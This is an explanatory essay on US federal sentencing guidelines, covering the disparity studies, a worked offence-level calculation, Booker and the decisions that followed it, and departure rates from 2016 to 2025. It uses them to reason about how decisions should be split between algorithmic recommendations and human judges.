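# What sentencing guidelines teach about dividing decisions between algorithms and people

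## What sentencing guidelines are and why they were introduced

A sentencing guideline is a published rule that converts facts about a crime and the offender's criminal record into a recommended sentence. The recommendation is usually a range of months, called the guideline range, from which the judge picks a number. Minnesota created a commission to write such rules in 1978, the US federal courts began using theirs on November 1, 1987, and other jurisdictions have since tried versions that bind judges to varying degrees. A guideline is in effect an algorithm that people carry out on paper. Its history is therefore relevant to deciding, wherever software makes recommendations about people, how much of a decision a fixed procedure should settle and how much a person should be free to change.

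### Sentencing before guidelines

For most of the twentieth century, American judges could impose almost any sentence within wide limits set by statute, and parole officials later decided when the prisoner went home. Neither had to give reasons. Berman explains in *Sentencing Guidelines* that, in theory, prison was supposed to rehabilitate, so officials needed room to fit each sentence to the offender's progress.

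Marvin Frankel became a federal trial judge in New York in November 1965 and sentenced his first defendant within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalled that nothing in law school had prepared him for it and that his colleagues were hardly better equipped. A bank robber could get anything from 0 to 25 years, and the sentence depended more on the judge than on the robber. In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, Frankel called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". As Berman reads him, Frankel blamed unequal sentences less on careless judges than on legislatures, which had never decided what punishment was for and so left each judge to rely on a private sense of justice.

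Frankel then helped to test the complaint by chairing the subcommittee that organised an experiment among the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Earlier research had compared different judges sentencing different people, so the gap between their sentences could have come from the cases. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, ruled out that explanation by sending the same files to fifty judges. Each file was a presentence report, the account of the crime and the defendant's background that a probation officer writes for the court. The main set was twenty real reports, with names and dates changed, that resembled the circuit's ordinary cases.

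In the first case, from the extortion and racketeering category, the most lenient judge gave 3 years in prison and the harshest gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The median was 10 years. Of the 45 judges whose sentences counted in that case, twelve gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less, so the spread was not produced by a few outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison at all. Parole would have reduced the differences in sentence length, since the earliest release dates in the first case ranged only from one year to six years and eight months. But it could not remove the disparity when one judge would imprison a defendant and another would give probation.

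The popular explanation, that some judges are harsh and others lenient, accounted for little of this variation. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the fifty judges by severity in thirteen of the cases. Twenty-nine had average ranks near the middle, yet 26 of those 29 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in some case and one of the ten mildest in another. Only three judges were consistent, two of them severe and one lenient. Long service on the bench did not bring judges closer together. The data fitted the idea that each judge followed a coherent philosophy and that there were many such philosophies. They would also fit the idea that a judge might sentence the same file differently on another day. Each judge sentenced each file only once, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

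The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and a few imposed unlawful ones, which suggests they took less care than in court. But they all worked from identical files, which removed the differences between probation officers that, in real cases, add to disparity (differences in sentence that the offence and the record do not justify). The pattern also held among judges with at least five years' service dealing with familiar kinds of crime, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results were reasonably close to courtroom practice.

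Two further files tested the effect of advice. Some judges received the file with a non-binding sentence recommendation from a fictitious chief probation officer, and the rest received it without one. In both files the recommendation matched the median sentence, but it made no statistically significant difference to the sentences judges gave or to how much those sentences varied. There were so few judges that the test would normally have detected only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more. Judges may also listen to an officer they know but ignore a stranger.

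Frankel proposed a permanent commission to study sentencing and write guidelines. Berman explains that he and other reformers did not trust legislatures with the detail, because legislators lacked time and expertise and would feel pressure to vote for harsh penalties. Sentences would still vary with individual circumstances, but the guidelines would settle roughly how much each circumstance counted, so that its weight no longer depended on the judge. Pennsylvania and Washington State followed Minnesota, and Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, recounts that the Senate report on the legislation attributed disparity to the "unfettered discretion" of judges and parole authorities. Berman thinks the idea was sound but poorly carried out at the federal level. Adelman and Deitrich,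 in *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing*, trace part of the trouble to Frankel himself.

### A worked example

The federal guidelines reduce a case to two numbers. The offence level, from 1 to 43, measures the seriousness of the crime, and the criminal history category, from I to VI, measures the defendant's criminal record. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025), a primer for practitioners, works through a bank robbery in which the robber brandishes a toy gun and takes $25,000. He also recruits a minor to drive the getaway car, but the calculation below leaves out the driver.

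| Fact | Levels |
|---|---|
| Robbery (starting level) | 20 |
| The money came from a financial institution | +2 |
| The robber brandished a "dangerous weapon", which includes a convincing toy | +3 |
| The loss was more than $20,000 but under $95,000 | +1 |
| The robber pleaded guilty and accepted responsibility | −2 |
| **Offence level** | **24** |

The robber's criminal record comes next. An assault conviction more than ten years old adds no points. A recent drug conviction with a short sentence adds one point, and committing the robbery while on probation for it adds two more. Three points put the robber in category II. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), a grid of 258 boxes, lists 57–71 months where the row for level 24 meets the column for category II.

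The statute alone would have allowed anything from 0 to 240 months. The guideline cuts that to a span of 14 months because Congress ruled that the top of a range may exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever is greater. The bottom of this range is 57 months, and a quarter of that is 14.25. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026), the amendments of November 2026 put the table inside a new guideline but kept the existing grid, so the example still holds.

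The arithmetic is mechanical, but people supply the inputs. If the prosecutor asks for a third level off for the guilty plea, the range drops to 51–63 months. If the judge finds that the robber never showed the toy gun, it drops to 41–51 months. A dispute over one fact can matter more than the judge's choice within the range.

### Binding, presumptive and advisory guidelines

Suppose the judge in this case thinks 42 months would be enough. Whether she can impose that sentence depends on how binding the guideline is.

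If the guideline range is 57–71 months and a judge thinks 42 is right, she generally cannot impose 42 under a binding guideline. Between 1987 and 2005, federal judges had to sentence within the range unless the Commission had provided a ground for leaving it or the case had some feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. Disagreeing with the range was not a valid reason to leave it. Under a presumptive guideline, the judge starts from the assumption that 57–71 months is right, but may go down to 42 if she gives strong reasons. The difference is one of degree, since even the binding federal rules had exceptions. It depends on how many reasons the law accepts for leaving the range and how strictly appeal courts review those reasons.

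An advisory guideline requires the judge only to consider the range. The federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory system violated the right to a jury trial because it relied on facts found by judges. In the Commission's example, the indictment never mentions the toy gun, and no jury has to find that there was one. The judge adds three levels after deciding that the gun was more likely than not part of the robbery, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court fixed the problem by making the guidelines advisory. The judge must still calculate the range correctly and start from it, but she may then impose 42 months based on the general sentencing factors in the statute. Yang notes that a later decision also allows the judge to do so because she disagrees with the Commission's policy.

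In ordinary use, a departure is any sentence outside the guideline range. Federal law long used the word more narrowly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025) describes two kinds of sentence outside the range: departures, which the guidelines manual itself provided for, and variances, which judges have been free to impose since *Booker*. In November 2025 the Commission removed the departure step from the manual.

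### Policies and predictions

Courts also use another kind of algorithm, the risk assessment, which scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Like guidelines, risk assessments use recorded facts, including the person's criminal record, to give a judge a short result. But a risk score is a forecast, while a guideline range such as 57–71 months reflects a policy about how much punishment a crime deserves.

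The difference affects whether anyone can check that the algorithm is right. If a tool gives a group of released defendants a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, researchers can count how many are rearrested. No later event can show that a bank robber deserved 57 months rather than 42, though people can still argue that the policy is too harsh or show that judges apply it unevenly. Criminal records blur the distinction somewhat, since a commission may count old convictions because they make the new crime more blameworthy, because they predict another one, or both.

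Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, that judges who receive a risk score may also weigh retribution and deterrence. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender for a grave crime may therefore accept the forecast but think that retribution or deterrence justifies prison.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

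Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple model to show how an algorithm and a judge differ. The algorithm uses only recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and previous convictions, and its prediction is f(X). The judge has those facts and also unrecorded ones, U, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. She is also exposed to noise, ε, such as her tiredness or a defendant's manner that does little to predict what he will do. Her prediction is g(X, U, ε). Here f and g are the ways the algorithm and the judge turn information into a prediction. The same model fits a guideline if a recommended range replaces the prediction.

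A judge who departs from the algorithm's recommendation because of U may correct a mistake that the algorithm could not detect, but if she departs because of ε, she adds a mistake of her own. It can be hard for her to tell which she is doing, because a defendant who looks at the floor may be ashamed or merely frightened.

Judges can also disagree because of g itself, since two judges can weigh the same facts differently. The Second Circuit experiment isolates this rather well because every judge read the same file and none met the defendant, so no judge had private knowledge of the case. The gap between 3 years and 20 years came from different weights, noise, or both.

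### What a departure rate leaves out

In any such system, the easiest thing to count is how often the human decision differs from the recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) reports that about 33 per cent of federal sentences in 2024 were variances. That figure alone can't distinguish judges who correct overly harsh guidelines from judges who follow their own preferences.

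Suppose, for example, that a guideline gives the right sentence in 80 cases out of 100. One judge departs from it only in the 20 cases where it is wrong and corrects each one, so all 100 defendants receive the right sentence. Another judge also departs 20 times, but at random. On average, 16 of those departures replace a right sentence with a wrong one, and only 4 occur where the guideline is wrong. Even if the judge corrects all 4, only 68 defendants receive the right sentence. Both judges have the same departure rate, but the second gets fewer sentences right than the 80 a judge would get right by always following the guideline.

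A low rate is no easier to interpret. Judges may follow the range because the rules are sound, or because they are rubber-stamping recommendations, approving wrong ones as readily as right ones. They may also follow it because the law gives them no choice, in which case the rate reflects how binding the guideline is rather than what judges think of it. Plea bargaining also makes the rate harder to interpret. About 97 per cent of federal defendants convicted of serious offences plead guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and some plea agreements settle how the guidelines apply, so a sentence inside the range may reflect a deal over the facts. Nearly a fifth of federal cases involve a reduction that the prosecution requested, often in return for help in convicting someone else, and a sentence lowered for that reason doesn't show that the judge disagreed with the rules.

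To judge the departures, researchers need evidence about which cases they occur in and what happened in those cases. That evidence is thin for risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override the tools and that few studies show when this helps or harms. Guidelines have no outcome to check, so researchers measure consistency instead. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge should see a similar mix of defendants, so a lasting gap between their average sentences suggests that the judges are the cause. This method can detect disparity between judges but would miss an error they all shared.

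## The US federal guidelines as binding rules, 1987 to 2005

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to stop federal sentences from depending on which judge a defendant got. The act created the Sentencing Commission to write sentencing ranges that judges would have to follow. It also abolished parole for new cases, so that the sentence announced in court would be close to the time served. Offenders had been serving 58 per cent of their sentences on average, and under the new law they had to serve at least 85 per cent.

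The U.S. Sentencing Commission built the guidelines largely from past practice, according to its 2004 assessment of the system's first fifteen years. Its staff took detailed data from 10,000 presentence reports and less detailed data on more than 100,000 sentences, and calculated the average prison time for each kind of crime. Those averages helped set the starting offence levels. Facts associated with longer or shorter sentences became additions to or subtractions from those levels. For many crimes, the guidelines kept roughly the average sentence judges had given and removed the variation around it. The Commission set higher levels where it thought judges had been too lenient, as with white-collar crime, and where Congress demanded harsher sentences, as with drugs.

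The Commission also foresaw that prosecutors would charge similar crimes differently, so it based the range largely on what the judge found at the sentencing hearing that the offender had done, and not just on the charges that led to conviction.

### When a judge could leave the range

Under the Act, a judge could depart from the guideline range only if the case had an aggravating or mitigating feature of a kind, or present to a degree, that the Commission had not adequately considered. To decide what the Commission had considered, the judge could look only at the Commission's guidelines, policy statements and commentary. A judge who thought the range too harsh for an ordinary case still had to sentence within it.

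*Koon v. United States* (1996) shows how the test worked. A federal jury had convicted two Los Angeles police officers, Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell, over the beating of Rodney King. Their offence level was 27 and neither had a criminal record, which gave a range of 70–87 months. The trial judge took off five levels because King had provoked the officers. He took off three more for a combination of reasons: other prisoners were likely to abuse them, they would lose their police careers, they had faced both state and federal prosecutions, and they were unlikely to reoffend. This lowered the range to 30–37 months, and he sentenced each man to 30. The appeal court considered the departures afresh and rejected all of them.

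In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court sorted possible reasons for departing from the range by how the Commission had treated them. The Commission had banned a few outright. It encouraged others, such as provocation, and a judge could use those unless the range already reflected them. Discouraged reasons counted only if they were present to an exceptional degree. If the manual didn't mention a reason, the judge had to decide whether it took the case outside the "heartland", the typical cases for which the Commission had written the range. The Court accepted provocation, the danger of abuse in prison and the double prosecution as reasons. It rejected career loss because any official convicted of abusing his powers could expect it, and the low risk of reoffending because the criminal history category already covered it.

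The Court also told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges, and to review a departure from the guidelines only for abuse of discretion rather than reconsider it from scratch.

Congress reversed this in April 2003 with the PROTECT Act. Appeal courts again had to review departures without deferring to the trial judge, and judges had to give specific written reasons for departing. If a departure failed on appeal, the judge could not justify it with a new reason when the case came back. Congress also ordered the Commission to make departures substantially rarer, so the Commission banned several grounds for them, including gambling addiction and the mere fact of a plea agreement. The stricter rules lasted less than two years, until *Booker* made the guidelines advisory.

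### How often judges stayed within the range

Members of Congress had worried about a steep rise in departures. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Downward Departures from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2003) confirmed that sentences below the range for reasons other than cooperation with prosecutors had risen from 5.8 per cent of cases in 1991 to 18.1 per cent in 2001. But the Commission estimated that the government had initiated about 40 per cent of these departures in 2001. Many came from districts on the Mexican border, where prosecutors with large numbers of immigration cases offered shorter sentences in return for quick guilty pleas. Outside those districts the rate was 10.4 per cent. Judges there were departing more often than before, but the increase was much smaller than the national figure suggested.

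*Koon* probably had little to do with it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a chapter of the 2004 assessment, cites evidence that the decision's effect was negligible. The government rarely appealed downward departures before or after *Koon*, bringing only 25 to 43 such appeals a year in five recent years. *Koon* changed how appeal courts reviewed departures, so it could directly affect only the cases that reached them.

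Many sentences fell outside the guideline range even when the guidelines were binding. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 64 per cent of sentences fell within the range in fiscal years 1999–2001. Another 18 per cent fell below it because the defendant had cooperated, and 17 per cent fell below it for other reasons. Cooperation accounted for most of the decline in within-range sentences up to 1994, and other departures accounted for the decline after 1995.

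Judges who stayed inside the range made little use of the choice it gave them. In 2002, about 60 per cent of offenders sentenced within the range got the lowest term it allowed. Of 911 judges with at least ten cases between 1999 and 2001, 880 chose the bottom of the range more often than any other part of it. Plea agreements often specified where in the range the sentence should fall, so these sentences did not always reflect the judge's own preference.

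### Whether judges became more alike

In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges in 26 federal court offices that assigned cases at random, using 77,201 cases from July 1981 to December 1993. To check that assignment was random, they interviewed court clerks and tested whether drug, fraud and violent cases were spread evenly among the judges. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months, because courts randomly assigned all cases, not just those that ended in conviction.

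Two identical judges would still have somewhat different average sentences, since one would happen to get more serious cases. Anderson and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this luck from real differences between judges. They estimated that the expected gap between two judges in the same office fell from 17 per cent of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11 per cent in 1988–93. The average sentence rose from 29 months to 35, so the gap in months shrank less, from 4.9 to 3.9.

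The result held when they followed the same judges over time and when they adjusted for the growing share of drug cases. Their most cautious comparison used the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, leaving out 1988 as a transition year. In that comparison, the figure fell from about 17 to 13 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The cause of the fall is less clear. The largest drop came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, as the guidelines took effect, but only about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 ended in a guideline sentence. Some crimes predated the guidelines, and many courts did not apply them until the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. Congress had also enacted mandatory minimums for drug crimes in 1986, which Anderson and colleagues suspected had contributed substantially. Parole officials, who had their own guidelines, may already have been evening out the time prisoners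 served before 1987. The study is therefore good evidence that judges' announced sentences converged, but weaker evidence that the guidelines alone were responsible or that actual prison time converged as much.

*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) used years further from the transition, comparing 1984–85 with 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. The study, by Commission staff, also relied on random assignment. It measured how much of the variation in sentences the judge's general severity could explain. In nine cities with at least three judges who had served in both periods, that share fell from 2.32 to 1.24 per cent. Among all eligible judges in 41 cities, it fell from 2.40 to 1.64 per cent.

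These shares are much smaller than the 17 per cent gap that Anderson and colleagues found because they measure judges' part in the total variation in sentences. Most of that variation comes from the difference between serious and minor crimes, so a judge could add several months to every sentence and still account for very little of it.

Both headline figures also miss much of the disagreement because they compare judges' averages. A judge who is hard on drug dealers and easy on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague who is the reverse. The Second Circuit experiment had found many such judges. In the Commission's study, differences of this kind were three to five times as large as differences in general severity, and they did not shrink among the judges who served in both periods. The influence of judges even grew in robbery and immigration cases.

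The share of variation in drug sentences associated with the city also rose, from 6.2 to 12.7 per cent. Cases are not spread among cities at random, and big cities may have had dealers with larger quantities when quantity began to count for more. Differences between the cities' prosecutors may also have contributed to the rise.

### How discretion moved to prosecutors

Before 1987 a judge who thought a charge too harsh could impose a lighter sentence, and parole officials could release the prisoner early. Binding guidelines and mandatory minimums took most of that power away. Judges now had to calculate a sentencing range from the charges and facts, so whoever supplied those had more influence over the sentence. Anderson and colleagues warned that making judges more consistent with one another may have worsened disparity earlier in the process. Police gained influence too, since an undercover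 agent who decides how much cocaine to buy also helps decide the sentence.

Suppose a man with no criminal record carries a pistol while selling cocaine, in an amount too small to trigger a mandatory minimum, and later pleads guilty. His offence level is 21 before counting the gun. The prosecutor has several options.

| Prosecutor's choice | Effect | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the sale and report the gun | The drug guideline adds 2 levels, for a total of 23 | 46–57 |
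| Charge the sale and agree on facts that omit the gun | The level stays at 21 | 37–46 |
| Charge the gun as a separate crime | A statute adds at least 60 months on top of the drug sentence | 97–106 |
| Charge the gun, then request a reduction for cooperation | The judge may go below both the range and the statutory minimum | About 43, after a typical cut of 56 per cent |

The crime is the same in every row. Within any one range, the judge can vary the sentence by 9 to 11 months, while the decision to add the gun charge lengthens it by 60. Only the prosecutor can make a defendant eligible for the cooperation discount, but the judge decides how large it is.

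The guidelines had a safeguard against the second option. A probation officer who learned about the gun could put it in the presentence report, and the judge could add the two levels despite the deal. But officers depended heavily on prosecutors for information. In a survey from the mid-1990s, 43 per cent of responding probation districts reported that guideline calculations in plea agreements were based on complete and accurate facts in no more than half of cases. The safeguard also only helped judges add conduct that the prosecutor had left out. They could do little to offset a gun charge that other prosecutors would not have brought.

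The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that all these outcomes were common. In a random sample of cases from 2000, 20 per cent of offenders who had used a gun received the separate statutory penalty, 35 per cent received the guideline increase and 49 per cent received neither. A few received both, and the margin of error was about ten points. Weak evidence about the gun may explain some of the difference. Another penalty doubled the mandatory minimum for drug dealers who had an earlier drug felony. Fewer than 7 per cent of dealers with such a record received that increase in 1995 or in 2000, and weak evidence can hardly explain this, because criminal records are easy to prove.

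Cooperation discounts varied just as widely. Prosecutors obtained them for 17.4 per cent of offenders nationally in 2002, but for more than 40 per cent in three districts and under 5 per cent in three others. In 2001 the discounts averaged 43 months, against 20 months for other downward departures, and they accounted for twice as much of the variation in sentences as those departures did. Some of this variation may be fair, since some defendants give much more useful help than others. Researchers could not tell, because nobody had compiled prosecutors' reasons into usable data. A judge who departed from the guidelines, by contrast, had to explain why in open court and face a possible appeal.

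Defenders of the guidelines could accept all of this. John Gleeson, a federal judge and former prosecutor, argued in 2003 that differences among prosecutors caused most of the remaining disparity, but that the guidelines had still achieved their essential goal of controlling judges. That is a fair reading of the two disparity studies. But defendants care about the whole sentence, not which official produced it, and neither study measured whether disparity from all sources combined went down.

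The Commission also replied that guidelines made sentencing visible. Researchers could once explain only 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in sentences, but by 2004 they could explain over 80 per cent. But if the parties agree to leave out the gun, the dealer's 37 months match his recorded offence level, and the data show only a judge applying the rules correctly.

### The objection to uniformity

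Other critics thought the guidelines made sentences too uniform. Anderson and colleagues defined disparity as variation caused by who makes the decision, and acknowledged that a system could eliminate it and still be unjust. If the rules leave out something that ought to matter, every judge will ignore it. In the early years, officials told field researchers that the rules gave too much weight to drug quantity and too little to the offender's circumstances. Officials who bargained around the guidelines were sometimes trying to correct this.

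As sentences became more alike, they also became much harsher. The typical federal felon sentenced in 1984 spent just under 25 months in prison, and one sentenced in 2002 could expect to spend almost 50. Mandatory minimums, the end of parole and changes in the mix of crimes all contributed, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that the guidelines had also contributed substantially.

Defenders of the guidelines argued that the rules left room for unusual cases, as *Koon* showed, and that ordinary cases should not depend on a judge's private view of what matters. If a rule gave some fact the wrong weight, the Commission could correct it for everyone at once, and frequent departures would help it find such rules.

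The law gave a crack dealer the same sentence as someone who sold 100 times as much powder cocaine, and over 80 per cent of crack defendants were Black. The Sentencing Commission concluded that the harms of crack did not justify this 100-to-1 ratio and recommended changing it, but Congress had not done so by 2004. Judges who agreed with the Commission therefore still had to apply the ratio in ordinary cases.

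## How often federal judges leave the range now that it is advisory

Federal judges gained the power to reject the crack ratio in December 2007, nearly three years after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. *Booker* had left open how much weight a judge must give the range and how closely appeals courts should check a judge who leaves it. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Rita*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, all decided in 2007.

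### From *Booker* to *Kimbrough*

At Freddie Booker's trial, the jury heard evidence of 92.5 grams of crack, which gave a range of 210–262 months. The judge then decided that Booker had more likely than not dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge imposed 360 months. The Supreme Court held in January 2005 that a judge could not raise a binding range in this way. A majority made the range advisory by striking out the provisions that bound judges to it, though some justices would have kept it binding and had juries find the extra facts. The majority also struck out the strict appeal review that Congress had tightened in 2003, so appeal courts would now ask only whether a sentence was reasonable.

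Justice Breyer wrote that it was up to Congress to act next. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025), an essay for the decision's twentieth anniversary, recounts that Congress never passed a replacement. The advisory system has now lasted longer than the binding one. It has done little to strengthen the role of juries, which the decision was meant to protect. Federal courts sentenced 2,996 people after trial in fiscal year 2003 and 1,824 in 2023.

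In *Rita v. United States*, the Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, because the Commission and the trial judge have then reached the same answer separately. The trial judge may not apply that presumption and has to consider whether the range suits the case. Appeal courts may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, but a judge who wants to avoid reversal is still safer sentencing within the range.

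*Gall v. United States* made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, left the conspiracy voluntarily and built a career before prosecutors charged him. His range was 30–37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. The appeal court reversed, holding that so large a reduction required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that test and told appeal courts to review every sentence, inside or outside the range, only for abuse of discretion. Judges must still give a stronger justification for a sentence far outside the range than for one just outside it.

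On the same day, the Court decided *Kimbrough v. United States*, which concerned the crack ratio. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228–270 months, which the judge thought excessive, and he imposed 180. The Court upheld the sentence. Judges could now leave the range because they thought the rule itself was wrong for ordinary cases.

Together, these decisions mean that appeal courts review sentences only lightly. Gertner (2021) argues in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* that appeal courts were well placed to criticise the guidelines and to describe what a good sentence outside them would look like, but have largely failed to do either.

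### The rate from 2016 to 2025

The share of sentences within the range fell from 69.4 per cent in fiscal year 2003 to 42.4 per cent in 2023, according to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*. The average sentence rose from 47.9 months to 52, although the mix of crimes also changed.

The annual rate has risen and fallen since 2016. The percentages below are for fiscal years ending September 30 and come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. "Departures" here has its narrow federal meaning and includes sentence reductions for cooperation.

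| Fiscal year | Within range | Variances | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48.6 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| 2017 | 49.1 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| 2018 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| 2019 | 51.4 | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| 2020 | 50.4 | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| 2021 | 42.8 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
| 2022 | 41.9 | 32.2 | 25.9 |
| 2023 | 42.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| 2024 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 21.3 |
| 2025 | 51.5 | 31.2 | 17.3 |

From 2022 to 2025 the within-range rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points, almost entirely because departures fell. Prosecutors had requested or agreed to most of those departures. Variances fell by only one point, so the rise is weak evidence that judges had come to agree more with the guidelines.

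The full breakdown for 2025 covers 66,036 cases.

| Outcome in 2025 | Cases | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5 |
| Below: cooperation with prosecutors | 5,423 | 8.2 |
| Below: early-disposition programme | 4,012 | 6.1 |
| Below: other departure backed by prosecutors | 863 | 1.3 |
| Below: departure without prosecutors' backing | 933 | 1.4 |
| Below: variance backed by prosecutors | 6,338 | 9.6 |
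| Below: variance without prosecutors' backing | 11,349 | 17.2 |
| Above: departure | 249 | 0.4 |
| Above: variance | 2,890 | 4.4 |

Early disposition is the discount for quick guilty pleas. In total, prosecutors backed a below-range sentence in 25.2 per cent of all cases, and judges went below the range without that backing in 18.6 per cent. The second figure overstates open disagreement, because court records show an objection to the defence's request in only about half of the 11,349 variances without prosecutors' backing.

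### How much of the rise reflects changed judging

Immigration cases made up 24,927 of the 66,036 cases in 2025. Judges sentenced within the range in 69.8 per cent of immigration cases and 40.3 per cent of all others. A larger share of immigration cases would therefore raise the national rate even if judges did not change how they sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range by Type of Crime* gives the 2022 figures needed to test this.

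| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration cases as a share of all cases | 27.5% | 37.7% |
| Immigration sentences within range | 53.0% | 69.8% |
| All other sentences within range | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| **All sentences within range** | **41.9%** | **51.5%** |

If immigration cases had kept their 2022 share of the caseload and each group had its 2025 rate, the national rate would have been 0.275 × 69.8 + 0.725 × 40.3, or about 48.4 per cent. The changed mix accounts for the 3.0-point gap between that and the actual figure. Using the 2025 mix with the 2022 rates instead gives 43.5 per cent, 1.6 points above the 2022 figure. The growth in immigration cases by itself therefore explains between a sixth and a third of the rise.

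Most of the remainder comes from changes within the immigration cases. Their within-range rate rose by 16.8 percentage points, while the share with an early-disposition departure fell from 28.0 to 13.1 per cent. Judges almost always grant these departures when prosecutors ask for them, so the fall mainly reflects what prosecutors offered and which districts the cases came from. Variances in immigration cases became slightly more common.

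The rate for the other crimes rose by 2.6 points, which contributed less than two points to the national increase. More than half of that 2.6-point rise disappears without a small residual category, labelled "Other". This category more than doubled in size, and nearly all of its sentences fall within the range. Variances outside immigration also rose, from 39.6 to 41.4 per cent of cases. Judges may have changed in ways these totals don't show, but the data give little reason to think they became more willing to follow the guidelines.

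### Northern California and Western Texas

The same guidelines apply nationwide, but how often judges sentence within the range varies widely by district. In 2025, judges in the Northern District of California sentenced 43 of 364 defendants (11.8 per cent) within the range, while those in the Western District of Texas did so for 7,749 of 10,142 (76.4 per cent).

Western Texas lies on the Mexican border, where immigration prosecutions are common, so case mix explains part of the gap. But it can't explain Northern California's low rate. Bribery and corruption cases had the lowest within-range rate of any type of crime nationally, at 22.6 per cent, and even that was almost twice Northern California's overall rate.

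Prosecutors are again part of the explanation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) breaks down their requests by district, using preliminary figures for October 2025 to March 2026. In Northern California, prosecutors requested a below-range sentence in 41.7 per cent of cases, leaving aside those involving cooperation or early disposition. Judges went below the range without such a request in 26.1 per cent. In Western Texas the two figures were 0.7 and 5.9 per cent. Judges there more often went above the range, doing so in 13.1 per cent of sentences, and they imposed 625 of the country's 1,433 above-range sentences.

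Within-range rates can also differ sharply between two border districts. Judges in Southern California sentenced within the range in 27.4 per cent of cases in 2025, far less often than judges in Western Texas, but 48.1 per cent of Southern California's sentences were early-disposition departures. Western Texas had twelve such departures that year.

### Whether the range still anchors sentences

A number acts as an anchor when people who start from it end up closer to it than they otherwise would. Judges could therefore leave the range often and still be influenced by it. For example, a judge who would have chosen 30 months without the guidelines might give 45 after calculating a range of 57 to 71 months.

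The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Peugh v. United States* (2013). When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the guidelines range was 30–37 months. By his sentencing, the Commission had raised it to 70–87, and the judge gave him 70. The Court ruled that this violated the Constitution's ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government had argued that an advisory range could not increase punishment, but the Court reasoned that judges still had to begin with the range, and that the Commission's data showed that when a range moves, "offenders' sentences move with it".

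*Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016) applied similar reasoning to a case in which the trial court used the wrong range. It used 77–96 months instead of 70–87, and imposed 77. Because that sentence fell within both ranges, the appeal court required further proof that the error had affected it. The Supreme Court held that a wrong range will usually be proof enough, because most judges use the range as their starting point. The sentence was the lowest in the wrong range but unremarkable in the correct one, which suggests that the judge was aiming for the bottom of the range.

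These cases show the mechanism well but don't measure it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Influence of the Guidelines on Federal Sentencing* (2020) tried to measure it using 862,193 cases from 2005 to 2017. The average sentence was below the average bottom of the range by 8.7 months between *Booker* and *Gall*, 9.9 months from *Gall* until September 2011, and 13.2 months in the six years after that. The percentage gap peaked at 24.3% in 2014 and had narrowed to 21.9% by 2017.

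Much of that gap came from discounts for cooperation, which cut sentences by about half. When the Commission left out cases in which a mandatory minimum or a prosecution request constrained the judge, along with some that were hard to measure, the 2017 gap shrank to 16.5 per cent. In an earlier series without these exclusions, the average sentence was 17.2 per cent below the average minimum in 2001, when the guidelines were binding, and 17.9 per cent below it in 2011, when they were advisory.

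The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that the guidelines still had a substantial influence, strongest for firearms and illegal re-entry and weakening for child pornography. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on averages, which can't show whether the guidelines influenced judges or judges simply agreed with them. If drug dealers start selling larger amounts, the average range and the average sentence will both rise, even among judges who never look at the range. A sentence far above the guideline minimum can also cancel out one far below it in the average.

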